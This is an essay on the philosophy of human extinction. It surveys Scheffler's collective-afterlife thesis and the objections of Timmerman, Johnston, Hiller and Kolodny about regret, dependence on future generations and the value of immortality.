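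Some philosophers think early extinction would be bad because humanity has unfinished business. Jonathan Knutzen argues that further cultural development could make our history more "collectively meaningful", and that extinction would prevent this. *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, a discussion note on his paper, replies that if collective meaning works like the meaning of an individual life, our reasons for preventing extinction are substantially different from the ones he gives.

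### Can we regret an end that is bad for nobody?

Timmerman thinks it would be appropriate to regret the end of humanity even if it made nobody's life worse. He first argues that humanity's end would do less damage than Scheffler supposes.

In one of Timmerman's examples, an artist, Alice, is carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition. The sculpture will melt by dawn, the organisers allow no photographs, and the guests won't discuss it with anyone who wasn't there. While she is working, Alice learns that no more children will be born. If her work gets part of its value from belonging to a tradition that will continue, she should now think it less worthwhile. Timmerman finds this misguided, since the same people will see the sculpture and enjoy it just as much, though he accepts that reasonable people may disagree. The example is set up so that only the future of the tradition could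 affect the value of her work, and it is hard to believe that it makes much difference.

Other projects would clearly suffer, but Timmerman argues that people could make up for the loss. If a young cancer researcher reasonably expected her life to have a total value of *n*, the end of humanity need not be bad for her overall as long as she can find new projects that bring the total back to at least *n*. He gives four reasons for thinking that most people could do this:

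- Most people already work mainly for the benefit of those now alive.
- The crisis would create new work, for example for therapists and careers advisers.
- People could stop making sacrifices for later generations and use up the earth's resources for their own comfort.
- There would still be a great deal of good to do, especially in fighting extreme poverty, where he thinks someone with even a moderate disposable income could save hundreds of lives.

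He restricts the argument to cases in which society holds together and most people have many years left to live.

Timmerman uses the example of the Griswolds, a family who spend years preparing for a trip to the Louvre. They take classes in art history, and art becomes a central part of their lives. The night before their visit, the museum burns down. They go cycling and see Versailles instead, and have a better holiday than they otherwise would have. Timmerman concludes that the fire was good for them overall, but that they are still right to be sorry about it.

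But the Griswolds could have gone cycling all along, and we could all be fighting poverty now. So the fourth reason, which Timmerman considers the most important, applies only to people who would otherwise have spent their time less well than they could. A doctor might already give all her spare time and money to the best causes she can find, some of which are meant to help people not yet born. She may have nothing better to switch to, and the end of humanity could be a net loss for her. Timmerman can accept this, since he claims only that humanity's end need not be bad for most people.

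Timmerman proposes two principles to explain why regret would still be appropriate. The Impartial Expectation Principle is that a negative attitude is more appropriate the further an outcome falls short, "from the point of view of the universe", of what a person justifiably expected. Suppose we have overwhelming evidence that intelligent life will appear on a distant planet in 2030 and thrive for hundreds of millions of years. We then learn that a black hole will destroy the planet just before any life emerges. Nobody is harmed, because nobody ever lives there, but he thinks it would be callous not to mind.

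According to the Partial Expectation Principle, regret on our own behalf is more appropriate when we lose something that we justifiably expected and wanted, and that was central to our "thick" selves, meaning our memories, desires, values and character. A woman may have turned down jobs, saved money and chosen a partner because she hoped to have children. Even if an infertile world offers her a different life that is just as good, she has lost the one she had been preparing for. Timmerman compares her to a man in one of Jeff McMahan's examples, who can be cured of a fatal disease only by a treatment that wipes out his memories and radically changes his personality. He may dread the treatment even if it would give him sixty good years.

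The impartial principle is the most direct answer to the indifferent person. It implies that his response doesn't fit what has happened, even though he has not contradicted himself. This answer assumes that humanity's future would have been good on balance. Timmerman makes that assumption and sets aside the anti-natalist view that it is better not to bring people into existence.

Both principles also depend on what people expected. Children who grow up knowing that they are the last generation never had grounds to expect a long human future, so neither principle gives them a reason to regret its absence. Scheffler thinks such people would lack confidence in their activities from the start. Timmerman could add other grounds for regret, but a principle that we ought to regret the absence of every good thing that might have existed would be too broad, because it would also require us to regret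 the lack of a magic lamp.

### Scheffler's later reasons for caring

In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), Scheffler gives four kinds of reasons for wanting humanity to survive and flourish. We love humanity. We have an interest in leading worthwhile lives, and our ability to do so depends on other people living after us. We want the things we value to last. Finally, our relation to future generations is partly reciprocal, because they depend on us for their existence and we depend on them for much of the value of what we do.

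Scheffler argues against philosophers who base our concern for the future on beneficence, a general duty to promote people's welfare. These philosophers must rank possible worlds with different numbers of people in them, and he wonders why the ranking they settle on should motivate us. Conservatism, which he had seemed to play down in his reply to Shiffrin, is now central to his argument. He borrows an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. A utilitarian doesn't mind whether we add something worth 5 units without destroying anything or destroy something worth 5 to add something worth 10, since we gain 5 units either way. A conservative would prefer the first option because she cares about the particular thing that the second would destroy. Scheffler thinks we can be attached in this way only to things we are acquainted with, so our concern for people who don't yet exist has to come from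 our attachment to what already exists.

Scheffler can therefore reply to Cholbi that a consequentialist would have reason to want humanity to continue, but that most of us have stronger reasons of our own. Timmerman's example of a distant planet supports this reply. Most of us would presumably grieve more for humanity than for a population of equally happy aliens, and an impartial principle cannot explain the difference.

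In a review of the book, the philosopher Hilary Greaves objects to Scheffler's appeal to our own interests. If he means self-interest, she finds it "somewhat grotesque" to give it much weight when the existence of quadrillions of people is at stake. Scheffler, she also observes, is pointing out that future generations already matter to us, not arguing from some impartial point of view that they ought to.

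That may be enough for most readers, but it will not move the man with the crosswords if he has no attachment that reaches beyond his own death. Scheffler's account of valuing does not say that he must form one. Interviewed by Richard Marshall in *Death, Afterlife, Justice and Value*, Scheffler explained that he has tried to say what it is for a person to value something, not what makes things valuable. To tell this man that he ought to care, we would need a principle that applies to him whatever he loves, and Timmerman's impartial principle is the most likely candidate.

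## Does humanity's survival matter more to us than our own?

Scheffler argues that in certain respects the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival and that of the people we love. Most people would deny this, as he expects, and he admits that the claim can seem "preposterous". His argument starts from the familiar fact that everyone now alive will soon be dead. We don't regard that as a catastrophe, but we would regard an end to births as one. If everyone became infertile, nobody now alive would die any sooner, and the only difference would be that no new people were born.

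Scheffler considers other explanations of why the prospect of extinction alarms us more than the prospect of our own deaths. We may be calm about our own deaths because they are inevitable, but extinction is just as inevitable in the infertile world, and people there are not calm. Another explanation is that infertility may alarm us because it would end society, which ordinary mortality does not do. Scheffler replies that this redescribes the same fear, since society would end only because there were no new people.

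An explanation based on expectations is harder to rule out. We have known since childhood that we will die, whereas people in the infertile world expected humanity to go on. Scheffler admits that someone who believed herself immortal until middle age would also take the truth badly. A fair test would compare how we feel about our own deaths with how people who had always known they were the last generation would feel about extinction. Scheffler finds it implausible that they would be as untroubled by extinction as we are by death, but he doesn't argue for this at length.

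### Needing humanity and wanting to save it

Scheffler's argument is about how much we depend on humanity's survival, not how much we would do to secure it. He thinks that if we are surprised by the claim that humanity's survival matters more to us than our own, this is mainly because we have overestimated our self-sufficiency, rather than overlooked our altruism. He also finds it encouraging that, although we cannot survive our own deaths, we can do something about threats to humanity's survival such as climate change and nuclear weapons.

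Scheffler thinks we would sometimes do more for humanity than for ourselves. Given a choice between dying sooner, with humanity surviving long after him, and living longer as the only human being on earth, he would choose the earlier death without hesitation. But he would also rather everyone died, himself included, than live on alone, because he thinks almost nothing would matter in a world without other people. He therefore warns against taking his choice as a sign of hidden altruism. In a variant Kolodny suggested to him, the alternative to the earlier death is living to old age, with humanity perishing when you do. Anyone who still prefers the earlier death can't be doing so to avoid solitude.

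### Is it selfish to need future people?

If our own lives can have value only if there will be future people, our concern for them seems selfish. Wolf and Frankfurt both make this objection, according to Johnston's Boston Review piece. Humanity's imminent end would take away our motivation to live worthwhile lives, so each of us has a self-regarding reason to hope it won't happen. According to the blog notes in *Kolodny, Niko*, Kolodny similarly suggests that our concern for the collective afterlife may ultimately be egoistic.

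Johnston points out that someone who needs humanity to last only a few generations after her death has no self-regarding reason to prevent global warming that becomes terrible later than that. To protect people in the more distant future, we would have to rely on impersonal benevolence, which is limited.

Frankfurt suggests that natural selection gave us our desire for humanity's survival. This does not by itself support the charge of selfishness, because knowing where a desire came from does not tell us what it is a desire for.

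According to Johnston, Scheffler replies to Wolf and Frankfurt that little depends on the word "egoism". But Hiller quotes him in 2018 as still saying that our devastation at the prospect of extinction "reveals some limits to our egoism".

Hiller discusses a story in which Abraham Lincoln stopped his coach to rescue some struggling pigs, then said he had done it only because leaving them would have bothered him all day. The philosopher Joel Feinberg answered that leaving them would not have bothered Lincoln unless he already cared about them. Hiller thinks we need to know more about Lincoln, such as whether he would happily have taken a pill to get rid of his feelings for pigs.

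Scheffler's drug, which gives people a false belief that humanity will survive, is a similar test, and he assumes that we would not be content with it. If he is right, we want more than peace of mind. But this doesn't rule out that we want humanity to survive mainly so that our own lives really are worthwhile, much as a scientist may want a theory to be true mainly because it is hers. Whatever our main reason, we would be vulnerable to what happens to people we will never meet, which is all the claim about dependence requires.

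### Oxygen, a prison and a tribe

Johnston objects that a thing can be necessary for everything we value without mattering more to us than what we value. Without the Big Bang, nobody would have a family to love, but it would be absurd to say that the Big Bang matters more to us than our families do. The same goes for oxygen, and both matter to us only because other things do.

Scheffler partly anticipates this objection in the lectures. He says that humanity's future, unlike oxygen, also matters to us in its own right, and that we would see its loss as a *reason* why other things mattered less. This answers the Big Bang example well, but it does not show that humanity's future matters more to us than our own lives or those of our friends.

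A woman who translates Hungarian poetry might find most of her projects pointless if Hungarian were about to die out. She would see this as a reason to give them up, and she would mourn the language for its own sake. If her brother died, she would eventually go back to translating. In Scheffler's sense, she depends more on Hungarian than on her brother. But if she could save only one of them, she would probably save her brother.

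Johnston argues that to find out whether we care more about the end of humanity or the deaths of our friends, we would have to imagine both equally vividly. Scheffler asks us to picture the end of humanity vividly, while we merely infer our friends' deaths from the fact that everyone dies. Johnston proposes a fairer test in which everyone you care about is in a prison that a bomb will destroy in an hour. You can free them to live out their normal lives, but if you do, a doomsday device will wipe out humanity after the last of them dies.

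Even this is not quite fair, because future people would vastly outnumber your friends, and a little benevolence towards each of them could decide your choice. So Johnston imagines that you are deeply connected to a tribe that makes up half of humanity and has become infertile. If the tribe dies now, the other half will restore the population in about four generations and then last for another three. He asks how much those extra generations would matter to you if securing them required the death of everyone you know. He doesn't know what he would choose and suspects that any guess he made would be too flattering.

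He offers another explanation for our calm about ordinary mortality. We love people knowing that they will die, and so have partly come to terms with their deaths, but we don't think of the human species as having a familiar lifespan. The end of humanity might therefore shock us in a way that a grandmother's death at ninety does not, even if she matters more to us than any number of unborn strangers.

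### Apples and oranges

Hiller argues that the comparison fails even if we accept Scheffler's account of how we would react. To measure how much our own survival matters to us, he says, we should imagine living on for as long as we now expect humanity to last. He gives three of the four possible situations a value, purely for illustration:

| | Humanity continues | Nobody comes after us |
|---|---|---|
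| We live on indefinitely | 11,000 | ? |
| We die at about eighty | 10,000 | 100 |

If we could live on indefinitely and then lost that ability, we would drop from 11,000 to 10,000, a loss of 1,000. If humanity then lost its future as well, we would drop to 100, a further loss of 9,900. Future generations therefore seem to matter almost ten times as much to us as our own survival.

This reasoning assumes that the values of the two goods simply add up. In Hiller's counterexample, a traveller crosses a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. Having both fruits is worth 110, having only the oranges is worth 100, and having neither is worth 0, because the traveller dies. If we take away the apples and then the oranges, the apples seem to be worth 10 and the oranges 100. But either fruit alone would keep the traveller alive equally well, so whichever we take away last seems to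 be worth more.

The ranking therefore depends on the empty cell in the table, which is the value of living on indefinitely without successors. If the two goods added up, that value would be 100 + 1,000 = 1,100, but nothing in Scheffler's scenarios establishes that figure. If the value were above 10,000, say 10,500, we would prefer that situation to our present one, and our own survival would matter more to us than humanity's, even though the other three numbers stayed the same.

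Hiller suspects that most people would choose to live on indefinitely even if nobody came after them. He argues that the people we love are irreplaceable, whereas one set of future people would be as good as another equally large and happy set. But he thinks this is a question for social scientists. They could ask people whether they would give up their own survival or humanity's if they had both, and which they would choose if they had neither, since the answers might differ.

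He finds the existing evidence mixed. Economists and psychologists generally find that people heavily discount benefits to future generations, and our record on climate change suggests the same, though what people buy may not reveal what they care about most deeply. Research on "generativity" points the other way. Generativity is a concern for later generations, which the psychologist Erik Erikson thought people develop especially in later life.

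Scheffler's last-human case has the advantage that you choose directly between your own survival and humanity's. But the survivor would be alone, which spoils the comparison, as his own comments make clear. Kolodny's variant removes the solitude, but everyone else still dies when you do, many of them young, so you might choose the earlier death for their sake. A better version would start in the infertile world, where you could either die at sixty, after which births would resume, or live to ninety, in which case they never would.

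Many people would probably choose to die at sixty and have humanity survive rather than live thirty more years and have it die out. Kolodny also thinks that we would sincerely see ourselves as having stronger reasons to choose humanity's survival (*Kolodny, Niko*). But thirty extra years are much less than the indefinitely long life in Hiller's table, and the happiness of billions of people is at stake, so someone who cared far more about herself than about any stranger might still choose to die at sixty.

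Scheffler comes close to Hiller's point in the second lecture. He considers the suggestion that, to be secure in leading a life full of things we value, we must believe in either a personal afterlife or a collective one, and he allows that this may be correct. If so, each belief can replace the other, like the apples and oranges. A traveller who has already lost her apples depends entirely on her oranges, and people who expect to die may likewise depend on humanity continuing. Hiller's argument does not refute this version of the comparative claim. But this version applies only to people who have already accepted that they will die, and it leaves open what they would choose if they could avoid death.

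### Would living for ever be any better?

Scheffler does have a reason to assign a low value to the empty cell. In his third lecture, *Fear, Death, and Confidence*, he argues that it is reasonable to fear death but that personal immortality would undermine our confidence in our values. So to live a life full of things we value, we must die and others must live on. When Marshall asked whether these claims were in tension, Scheffler replied that they are simply two facts about human experience and the nature of human value.

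Danaher sets out the argument of the lecture in another piece for IEET. Scheffler gives roughly three reasons:

- **Stages of life.** What counts as an achievement depends on the stage of life we are at, so learning to read is an achievement for a child but not for most adults. An endless life would not have such stages.
- **Loss and danger.** We understand ideas such as illness, harm and safety partly through our knowledge that we can die at any moment and will die eventually.
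- **Scarce time.** Our choices have weight because doing one thing means giving up another. Someone with endless time could always do the other thing later.

This differs from the philosopher Bernard Williams's better-known argument that an immortal would eventually run out of projects that gave her a reason to go on living. His example was Elina Makropulos, a fictional woman who is tired of life after 342 years. As Danaher explains in a separate IEET article, Scheffler replies that if our projects are limited, they will run out in a finite time, so boredom threatens any very long life, not just an endless one.

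According to Danaher, Scheffler's argument in the third lecture is about a life that *cannot* end. Someone who had stopped ageing but could still die by falling off a cliff would have good reason to be careful, though Danaher thinks some of the argument would apply to her too. In Hiller's table, we live only as long as humanity would have lasted, which is a finite time. Hiller therefore sets the third lecture aside, and the lecture gives Scheffler at most a partial reason for filling the empty cell with a low number.

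Kolodny finds it puzzling that Scheffler defends the fear of death. A woman of forty would understandably fear losing several decades of good life, but Scheffler thinks we also fear simply ceasing to exist. If living forever would leave us unable to value anything, it is unclear what we would gain by escaping death. Kolodny mentions one possible answer, that we might always want a little more life without wanting endless life. A child at the beach can beg for another ten minutes every time her parents call her without wanting to stay forever.

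Kolodny also challenges each of the three reasons. An endless life could have endlessly many stages. Immortals could still suffer injury and loss, which might be even worse for them. Things other than time can also be scarce, because immortals would still face deadlines. An immortal astronomer who sleeps through a once-only event in the night sky could regret it for ever. Kolodny thinks Scheffler has shown at most that immortals might not have human values.

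In his reply to Kolodny, as Johnston reports, Scheffler emphasises how much our sense of what is worth caring about depends on seeing ourselves as mortal. He similarly told Marshall that much of the pressure to form values comes from our awareness of how little time we have, and that we have little or no idea what, if anything, would matter to immortal beings. This is a fair response to the point about deadlines, since the astronomer needs some reason to care about the night sky before she can regret missing any of it. But if we have little idea what immortals would value, we can't be confident that they would value less than we do.

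### Time and attachment in Scheffler's later work

*One Life to Lead* (2025), Scheffler's book on time and attachment, does not appear to withdraw any of this, but it helps him with one of Kolodny's objections. The Roman poet Lucretius argued that we should not mind being dead, because we do not mind the time before we were born. Kolodny points out that this kind of reasoning oddly implies that we should not fear a bad future if it resembles a bad past.

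In the new book, Scheffler defends our habit of treating the past and the future differently. Most people would rather have suffered two hours of pain yesterday than face one hour tomorrow, as Thomas Nagel explains in his 2026 review for the London Review of Books. Scheffler thinks such attitudes are part of leading a life in time, so he can say that we may fear a future without us while staying calm about the centuries before we were born.

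As Nagel describes it, Scheffler holds that nobody can value everything, and that giving special weight to friends and family is part of valuing those relationships, not a bias. This is in some tension with Scheffler's statement in the lectures that the existence of people we don't know matters more to us than the survival of people we love.

In *One Life to Lead*, Scheffler describes what we want to survive as humanity itself, a "temporally persisting form of life" in which we take part. Metz's view is close to this. He accepts that we reasonably care more about humanity's future than about ourselves and our loved ones, and explains this by our attachment to humanity. If they are right, we are attached both to our friends and to humanity, as a translator may love both her brother and Hungarian, and we are not ranking strangers above our friends. We can depend on humanity for much of what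 we do without loving it more than we love them.
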